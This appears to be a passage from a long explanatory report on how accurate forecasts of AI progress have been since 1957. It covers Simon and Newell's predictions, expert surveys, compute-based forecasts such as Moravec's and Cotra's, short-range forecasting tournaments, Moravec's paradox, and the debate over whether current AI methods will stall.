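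Transformers are less prone to this failure because they apply the same weights at every position, and attention can copy whatever is there, much as a variable can hold any value. Marcus could fairly answer that people designed attention, so the models do have useful structure built in. He also counts AlphaGeometry and chatbots that run code as successes for hybrid systems.

Those who disagree, such as Sutton in "The Bitter Lesson", expect hand-built parts to help for a while and then become unnecessary. AlphaZero fits this pattern, and so does olympiad geometry, where a symbolic engine was essential in early 2024 but a general model worked without one in 2025.

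The evidence so far suggests that networks can learn to do much of what Marcus thought had to be built in, at least when they use a general design like the transformer. They still benefit from exact tools, but this probably doesn't mean they need those tools built in, since accountants also benefit from spreadsheets without needing one built into their minds.

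## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been since 1957?

The best-known forecasts of AI progress from 1957 to 1970 were too optimistic by decades. Since about 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated progress, above all in mathematics. They have been most accurate when predicting something people already measured, about a year ahead. The table lists the main long-range forecasts and one notable short-range miss.

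| Made in | Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion by 1967 | Early chess programs | Happened in 1997 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer proves an important new theorem by 1967 | The Logic Theorist | 1996 at the earliest, 2026 without question |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: critics value a computer's music by 1967 | An early composing program | No agreed date |
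| 1957 | Simon and Newell: most psychological theories take the form of programs by 1967 | Simulations of human problem solving | Didn't happen |
| 1962 | I. J. Good, mathematician: machines take on the hardest problems of science in 1978 | A personal guess | Decades too early |
| 1967 | Minsky: AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Programs of the 1960s | Not by the 1990s |
| 1972 | 27% of 67 computer scientists: adult human-level AI by 1992 | Expert opinion | Didn't happen |
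| 1998 | Hans Moravec, roboticist: cheap computers match the brain's power in the 2020s | Trends in hardware | Roughly right about hardware |
| 2004 | Levy and Murnane, economists: computers will struggle to drive in traffic | Nobody could write the rules | Google had cars driving themselves in traffic by 2010 |
| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra, AI forecaster: human-level AI around the 2050s | Trends in compute | Open, but one input was far too low |
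| 2021 | Forecasters on the platform Hypermind: 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022 | Combined judgement | 50.3% |

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon presented the four predictions on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to extracts on the blog Conversable Economist, Simon warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", but he described early progress toward each prediction. Several computers could play rudimentary chess, and the Logic Theorist was proving theorems and helping researchers predict how people solve problems. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music that "a competent judge" had described to him as aesthetically interesting.

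Forecasters assumed that this early work would advance quickly, but the combinatorial explosion slowed progress. Computers took 40 years to beat the world chess champion, instead of the predicted ten. When the theorem prediction came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that few people outside the subject had heard of. The theorems computers proved in 2026 are important enough to settle the question, but they came 59 years after the deadline.

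The other two predictions are harder to judge. In the 1980s and 1990s, David Cope's composing program wrote pieces in the style of Bach that some listeners thought were by Bach, but nobody had specified which critics would judge the music, or how. In psychology, the idea that the mind processes information became standard, but most theories were never written as programs.

In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. This is defensible only if the dates don't matter. He saw earlier than most people what kinds of things computers would eventually do, but a computer became chess champion 30 years later than he predicted.

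### Good, Minsky and the first survey

I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, kept changing his estimate, as Muehlhauser found by tracing the original publications. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine equal to a human baby to follow at many times the expense, then a "baby Newton", and then an explosive development in science, and he guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

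In 1965 I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", better than any person at every intellectual activity, would arrive by the end of the century. In 1970 he estimated 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given eight years before. Good deserves some credit for giving ranges, which few others did, but his last range ended in 2004 without such a machine.

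Minsky was vaguer in 1961, when he said at age 33 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. The word "may" makes this almost impossible to prove wrong, though he died in 2016 without seeing it happen. In 1967 he made a firmer prediction, that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that period ended in the 1990s, when programs still translated poorly and couldn't reliably name the objects in a photograph.

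Some people who knew the field were skeptical. At the 1961 MIT lectures, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on translation, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

In 1963 Claude Shannon expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years. He thought neural networks had a "long-range future" but would probably produce nothing spectacular in the next decade or two. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He was somewhat too hopeful about heuristics, but his view of neural networks was among the best forecasts of the period. Backpropagation became widely known 23 years later, in 1986, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

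Muehlhauser points out that most early papers on AI gave no dates. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so the published forecasts probably make the field look more optimistic than it was. The earliest known survey supports this. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 (figures are rounded). The last group was the largest, and by most people's standards it was right that no such computer would exist by 2022. Muehlhauser found no other survey on the question until 2005.

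### Two quotations that need correcting

In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. The quotation is still cited as the standard example of hype. Minsky denied saying it as soon as he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot described in the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspelled the robot's name and gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

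Minsky later said that in 1970 he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of either man saying this before 1977, so what Minsky expected in 1970 remains uncertain. His 1967 statement is a better example of his optimism, and nobody disputes that he wrote it.

The other quotation is genuine but usually appears without its context. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". He was discussing comparative advantage, the principle that machines will take over the tasks where they beat people by the most, even if they could also do the rest. He expected people to keep jobs that required handling rough surroundings flexibly, serving others face to face, and solving some kinds of problems.

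Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon meant full human-level AI. The context does show that Simon didn't expect machines to put everyone out of work. But comparative advantage would apply even if machines could do everything, so it doesn't narrow his incorrect claim about what they would be able to do by 1980.

### Forecasts that expected too little

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving as an example of work that would be hard to automate. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic responds to many sights and sounds, and they found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would reproduce this. The evidence at the time supported their view. In March 2004, the best driverless car in a government-sponsored desert race covered less than eight miles of a course of more than 140.

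Six years later Google revealed that its cars had driven themselves for many thousands of miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over. Levy and Murnane had assumed, as Bar-Hillel did, that people would have to write down what the machine needed to know. They were less wrong about jobs, their main subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* puts the driverless share of American ride-hailing trips at only 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024.

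Forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, a set of problems from school mathematics contests. In 2021 the best program scored about 7%. Forecasters on Hypermind expected the top score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but by then Google's Minerva had scored 50.3%.

A larger test began in 2022, when 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. Some were experts in those risks and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

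| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four failures all come from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so they aren't independent. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They overestimated by a factor of 30 to 60 how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

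AI researchers forecast progress more accurately in a 2016 survey than in a 2022 one. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded both surveys, which asked the same questions about when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Of the milestones he could grade in 2023, the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 had placed six too early and six too late, and only one fell outside their 90% range. Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and none came later. Those respondents predicted that a computer would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had reached that level in 2019.

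Alexander suspects that many respondents had a feeling for how distant a task sounded and gave roughly the same number of years whenever anyone asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. Answers also depended heavily on wording, even when two questions meant nearly the same thing. In 2016, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but expected them to be able to take over every occupation only by 2138.

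The 2016 researchers forecast progress in translation more accurately than in mathematics. They expected programs to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023, and the 2022 group said 2027. Both dates were close, since by 2025 the best programs were translating better than professionals in many language pairs. But the 2016 group expected programs to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. The 2022 group expected this in 2037, and it happened in 2026.

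### Forecasts from computing power

Some forecasters tried to avoid intuition by estimating how much computing the brain does and projecting when computers would match it. Muehlhauser knows of only three forecasts of human-level AI that individuals published between 1971 and 1992. All three used this method, and two were by Hans Moravec.

Moravec explained his reasoning most fully in a 1998 paper, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* Robot vision programs needed about a billion instructions a second to do what he thought the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s. A graphics card on sale for about $1,600 in 2022 could do roughly 80 trillion simple calculations a second, so his hardware forecast was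 very good for one made 24 years earlier. But it covers only the cost of running a brain-sized program and leaves out the much larger cost of training one.

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020, written for Open Philanthropy, dealt with training directly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the method:

1. Guess how much compute it would take to train a human-level system. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, such as the brain's own computing power and all the calculation done by nervous systems during evolution, and gave each a weight.
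2. Project how much compute developers will be able to buy, from the price of chips and the money available.
3. Adjust for algorithmic progress, which makes each unit of compute go further.
4. Find the year in which the supply reaches the requirement.

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and later estimates put the figure at about 200%. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, which found gains equivalent to 68% a year. She lowered that figure because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to beat. Progress on the broad task was faster, because much more remained to be discovered about language models than about matching a 2012 image network.

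Combined, Cotra's figures imply that effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, while the later estimates imply a factor of 10.7. If human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, steady growth at the first rate would take 22 years to reach it, and at the second rate 12. Correcting only Cotra's figure for algorithms raises the yearly factor from 3.6 to 8.3 and shortens the time to 13 years, so that figure accounts for nearly all of the difference.

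Cotra had said in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. A critic who blogs as Nostalgebraist pointed out that this part rested on little evidence. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, objected that the model used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress, and so made its conclusion look more certain than it was.

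Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's estimate of a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". This judgement compares that forecast with newer ones, so the error in the date hasn't been measured yet, unlike the error in the growth rate. Many experts still give dates close to Cotra's original estimate.

### Scoring forecasts a year or two ahead

Forecasts with short deadlines are easier to score. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, assessed forecasts on 69 questions from a prize contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. He found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, leaving no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. The forecasts were only slightly better than chance and clearly worse than the site's average. Some questions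 had little to do with AI, including one group about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI reports on a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted end-of-year figures.

| Measure | End of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
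| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | About $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

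Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was far off. The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue.

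Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Respondents who gave early dates for human-level AI predicted benchmark results a year ahead about as well as those who gave later dates, so success at these short-term predictions is little help in judging whose date to trust.

Progress fell short of more aggressive forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a top SWE-bench score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Revenue was again the exception, with OpenAI's slightly ahead of the scenario.

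The State of AI Report has made 69 yearly predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. This record is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time.

In January 2026, Cotra chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of 13 August. AI had done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem in the year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple story game. Among the harder tasks, she counted producing a publishable paper in a top mathematics journal as beaten "in spirit", because AI had found the results but might not have written them up well enough. Planning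 a wedding for 100 guests remained far off.

She concludes that milestones are arriving 30 to 50% faster than she expected. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By mid-August it had completed three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, slightly ahead of her forecast. The main surprise was how fast AI progressed in mathematics.

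Other forecasts were further off. In 2025 a panel of AI experts and superforecasters gave a median chance of about 20% that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems with a million-dollar prize, by 2030, and 60% by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the Riemann proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

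The panel's low figure for 2030 isn't quite as bad as it looks. Under its question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so a forecaster could have expected a solution soon and the official decision much later.

### The panel's forecast for human-level AI

The same panel has made a forecast that can't be checked yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times what people would be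 paid for the same work.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' range was wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Panel members also predicted how difficult the software tasks completed by AI would be at the end of 2026. The research group METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this by how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and experts expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

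The panel also answered before the Navier-Stokes and Riemann results. People who publish their own AGI forecasts had already begun to move their dates earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a number of these forecasters. Nearly all who changed their estimate during 2025 moved it later, but everyone who changed it between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

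## What does the change of methods suggest about forecasting AI?

The move from hand-written rules to learning supports one lesson well, which is to check whether an argument that machines can't do a task assumes the methods of the day. Five other lessons people often draw from it are only partly right. There have been only about two changes of method in 65 years, too few to show when the next will come. Well-informed people still disagree about whether today's methods will stall.

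### Are AI forecasts always too optimistic?

The best-known forecasts of 1957 to 1970 missed by decades, but researchers learned from them. Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow expert systems. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the peak of that boom, to warn colleagues against overselling.

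Anyone who treated "AI forecasts are too optimistic" as a rule would have done badly from about 2015. Matthews describes making this mistake in *The AI people have been right a lot*. After a conference that year, he wrote that people who could be helping the world's poorest were worrying about a technology that didn't exist. He reasoned that if AI were about to matter, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now says he was obviously wrong, and that most computer scientists hadn't expected deep learning to get so far either. Even forecasts that looked wild could be too low. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews says the actual figure is on course to reach $650 to 700 billion.

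Matthews praises a group whose bets succeeded, and he also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose predictions were often wrong. Past forecasts have erred in both directions, so the direction of past errors is a poor reason to adjust a new forecast up or down.

### "Machines can't do that"

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus both assumed that a machine's knowledge had to be explicit. Economists still made this assumption in 2013, a year after AlexNet. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, quotes Frey and Osborne's influential study of which jobs computers might take over. Frey and Osborne held that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency.

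Later economists made the same mistake with a newer method. In the late 2010s they described AI as a technology for making predictions cheap. That suited the trained classifiers of the time, but models soon began to write essays and draw pictures. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng showing what AI could and couldn't do. It leaves out question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics.

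Some limits do hold for every method. No program, including a neural network, can settle every statement in the logic that Wang tackled in 1958. That limit is a theorem about all possible programs, but Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had no such theorem to support their arguments.

This lesson holds up best of the six, but it is easy to take too far. A flaw in an argument that machines can't do something doesn't mean that they soon will. Someone who recognized the flaw in Bar-Hillel's reasoning in 1960 and therefore expected excellent automatic translation by 1970 would have made a worse forecast than he did.

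### The first-step fallacy

A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, described the "first-step fallacy", which is to believe that because a simple program works, more of the same will lead to useful machine intelligence. According to the article, the next step usually ran into the combinatorial explosion. The 1954 translation demonstration is a clear case. Six rules were enough for sentences the designers had picked, but adding more rules never led to good translation of ordinary text.

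Other first steps did lead to more capable systems. The networks that read handwritten digits in the 1980s were direct ancestors of AlexNet. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a later example in his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. GPT-1, an early language model, trained on a fairly small and narrow collection of text, mostly fiction as he remembers it, and models like it did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern, though nobody had trained it to.

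Researchers can often distinguish these cases by comparing a few results at different sizes, but not from one impressive result. Suppose a program takes one minute on a four-step problem, three minutes on a five-step problem and nine on a six-step problem. If the pattern continues, a 20-step problem will take about 82 years. The networks' results, by contrast, kept improving as people added data and compute. Early success is therefore weak evidence until someone has measured how the method performs on harder problems.

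### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He thought this was because animals have had about a billion years to evolve skill at seeing and moving, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He also thought people overestimate how hard abstract thought is because they are bad at it.

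*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) develops this explanation. The human genome is more than 100,000 times too small to record the strength of every connection in a brain, so evolution can only have shaped the brain's design and the way it learns. Skills that are both ancient and vital to survival had the most time and the strongest selection pressure to improve, and nearly everyone is good at them. Erdil thinks people judge a task's difficulty by how much people's performance varies, which is why chess looks harder than walking. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and much of software engineering before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit that prediction well.

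Other evidence supports it. *CogToM* (2026) tested language models on questions about what other people see, know and believe. On its perception questions, two human experts agreed on every answer, but the models' accuracy averaged below 30%. On most other kinds of question, the models' accuracy was close to the experts' rate of agreement.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has properly tested the idea and that it mainly reflects what researchers choose to work on. Suppose there are 400 tasks, and difficulty for people has nothing to do with difficulty for machines:

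| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for people | 100 tasks, such as judging how bright a picture is | 100 tasks, such as playing soccer |
| Hard for people | 100 tasks, such as searching the web | 100 tasks, such as predicting share prices |

Researchers rarely discuss judging the brightness of pictures, which is trivial, or predicting share prices, where nobody makes much progress. If they discuss only soccer, web search and the 198 tasks like them, tasks that are easy for people will seem hard for machines, and vice versa, but the full table shows no such pattern. The essay adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field.

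Recent measurements also count against a simple reversal. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with three language models on five types of puzzle, including mazes, sudoku and arithmetic. Within each type, puzzles that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72, whereas a reversal would have produced negative correlations. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, and the logarithm of the time people took accounted for about 80% of the variation in success.

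*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on long computer tasks, has evidence for both sides. The agents did badly on 76% of the tasks expected to be hard for people, but also on 44% of those expected to be easy. In the easy group, much of the trouble came from reading the screen and interacting with it.

These findings are compatible, because the puzzle and software studies each compared tasks of a single kind, while Moravec compared tasks of different kinds. A forecaster can reasonably expect AI to manage a two-hour programming job before a two-week one. But the forecaster can't conclude that machines will find proofs harder than folding laundry just because people do.

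### Computing power or judgements about methods?

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls a disagreement with his adviser, John McCarthy, in the 1970s. McCarthy thought existing computers were good enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's work on robot vision had shown him that the laboratory's computer was far too slow even for that. Moravec was right about the computers, and his later forecast of cheap brain-scale hardware in the 2020s was also good.

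His dates still moved a long way:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | When a machine could have them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | Not revised | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | About 2030, for $1,000 |

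The delay was partly because nobody funded a project on the scale of Apollo, but his estimate of how much computing the brain does also rose a hundredfold. He could extrapolate the price of computing from a chart, but he had to guess the rest. Cotra's 2020 report had a similar weakness, with good figures for spending and chips but a poor one for algorithms.

In a 2025 article, Erdil tries to forecast progress on tasks that no machine can do yet. He estimates that running a brain takes about 10^15 operations a second and training one takes about 10^24 in all. Developers already have enough compute for both, so they still lack a good enough learning algorithm. He assumes that the compute needed to discover one lies between what researchers have already used, at most about 10^30 operations, and 10^45, a physical limit on what evolution could have used, with each power of ten equally likely.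 If the total used by researchers grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for mistakes in the model, and regards the resulting 10% as conservative.

The answer depends heavily on the upper limit. If the limit were 10^36, the same reasoning would give 50% before the halving. Compute trends are a sound way to forecast compute, and they would have corrected McCarthy's error. Using them to predict when AI will gain an ability still requires a judgement about methods, even when that judgement is written as a number.

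### Are experts poor judges of rival methods?

Minsky and Papert expected networks with several trained layers to be sterile, and an anonymous reviewer made the same kind of mistake more clearly in 1988 by dismissing IBM's translation work. But leading researchers took up probability soon after Pearl's book, and Wilks, who favoured linguistic knowledge, judged IBM's program fairly. The people behind a new method were not always better judges of it, since IBM's own group had expected grammar to beat trigrams.

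Experts in the dominant method are usually right about a rival method's current faults. Their expertise helps much less in predicting whether anyone will overcome those faults, and Minsky and Papert got that prediction wrong.

### Could a reader in 1965 have picked the right critic?

Muehlhauser tried to work out how he would have reacted to the early critics at the time. He read four chapters of a 1961 book against AI by Mortimer Taube, a librarian, before stopping. Taube first argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He thought this ruled out intelligent machines, but he never seems to have explained why it wouldn't also rule out intelligent brains. He used Gödel again to argue that translation requires intuition, which computers can't have. He also appeared to claim that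 machines can't learn, though he admitted that some programs already learned to play games.

Muehlhauser didn't expect much from Dreyfus, a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger. But after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, he judged its criticisms largely correct and made for roughly the right reasons.

Readers at the time had sensible grounds for ignoring Dreyfus. He had no background in computing and contradicted people who did, and most outsiders in that position are wrong. But he discussed particular programs, said where they had stalled, and made claims that experiments could test. An argument against machine intelligence is also weaker if it applies equally to people, as Taube's main argument does. Most of Dreyfus's arguments don't, although Papert showed that the one about the horse race does.

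So a careful reader could probably have distinguished Dreyfus's criticism from Taube's. Separating Dreyfus's good diagnosis from his bad conclusion about digital computers was harder. Muehlhauser treats the conclusion as loose wording and thinks Dreyfus meant computers programmed in the style of the 1960s. This is generous, because Dreyfus explicitly ruled out digital computers. An ordinary computer can imitate any machine that someone can describe exactly, but as Shannon pointed out in 1961, nobody could describe the brain in such detail. Training avoided that problem, because people can describe how a network learns without describing what it will learn.

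Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have been swept up in the hype if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. If he had spent more than 40 hours, he thinks he would have come closer to the caution of Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't be sure, because he reads Dreyfus already knowing what happened next.

In 1961 McCarthy told Pierce that Pierce's picture of computing was "static" and relied on the machines of the day. Pierce said he was "not at all converted". Pierce was the better guide to the next 30 years, but McCarthy was better over 60, so which of them to trust depended on how far ahead one wanted to forecast.

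### What two changes can prove

The move from rules to statistics around 1990 and the move to deep learning in 2012 make two changes of method in the 65 years from 1960 to 2025. If such changes arrive at random at a steady average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − e^(−rt).

With r = 2/65 and t = 10, this is 26%. The result depends on what counts as a change:

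| Changes counted | Number | Chance of another within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From rules to learning, with statistics and deep learning as one method | 1 | 14% |
| Statistics and deep learning separately | 2 | 26% |
| The same two, plus generative models and models that use extra compute to reason before answering | 4 | 46% |

Even if people agree on the count, the estimate is still very uncertain. Two events could easily come from a much lower or higher underlying rate, and the usual 95% confidence interval around the 26% runs from 4% to 67%. The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, because far more people are looking for new methods than in 1960, and AI systems are now looking too.

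Ten years of results may not show which forecaster was right. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that predicting no change works well until a change comes. At the rate of two changes in 65 years, there is a 74% chance that the next ten years will bring none. If none comes, someone who had called a change impossible would score better than someone who had given it the correct 26% chance. Sempere also notes that forecasters may not have considered the possibility that turns out to be right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worried about advanced AI for years, didn't foresee large language models.

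Adding more old forecasts wouldn't solve the problem. Muehlhauser examined 65 published dates for human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups of people. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that most long-range forecasts are hard to learn from because they are vague, don't include probabilities, and lack a simple forecasting method to compare them with. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear what would have counted as one.

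### Will today's methods stall?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will need replacing. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports his calculation. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at about three bytes each, or as much as 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes. He concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

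The comparison is weaker than it looks. Much of what a child sees from one second to the next is the same, so the bytes aren't equally informative. Children born blind also grow up to reason as well as sighted people. And leading models now train on images too, so a limit on models trained only on text wouldn't necessarily apply to them.

As more direct evidence, LeCun says that models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions, according to Nam (2026) in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. His company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" meant to make such predictions. He expects the next breakthrough to come from systems that can act in the physical world, as Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*. The failures on simple visual puzzles partly support him, although scores on those puzzles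 have risen quickly.

Sutton also has doubts, which may surprise readers of "The Bitter Lesson". In Patel's paraphrase, a system that learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. The need for them suggests that developers are scaling up the wrong thing.

Amodei argues that AI has overcome the same barrier before. Since 2017 he has held that clever techniques matter little compared with compute, the amount, quality and breadth of data, training time, and a goal that remains useful as training continues. He says that reinforcement learning now improves with scale as learning from text did, and that scores on mathematics contests rise by a similar amount each time training time is multiplied by the same factor. He expects training on a broader range of tasks to produce broader ability, as training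 on broader text did for GPT-2.

He agrees that models need far more words than a child does and calls this a puzzle. He suggests that a model starts from random numbers, while a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so training has to supply some of what evolution gave the child. He sees a 90% chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

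Each man runs a company that depends on his being right. The mathematical results of 2026 favour Amodei's view, since many critics had expected language models to fail at original proofs. But a computer can check a proof, and Amodei is least certain about work that is harder to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

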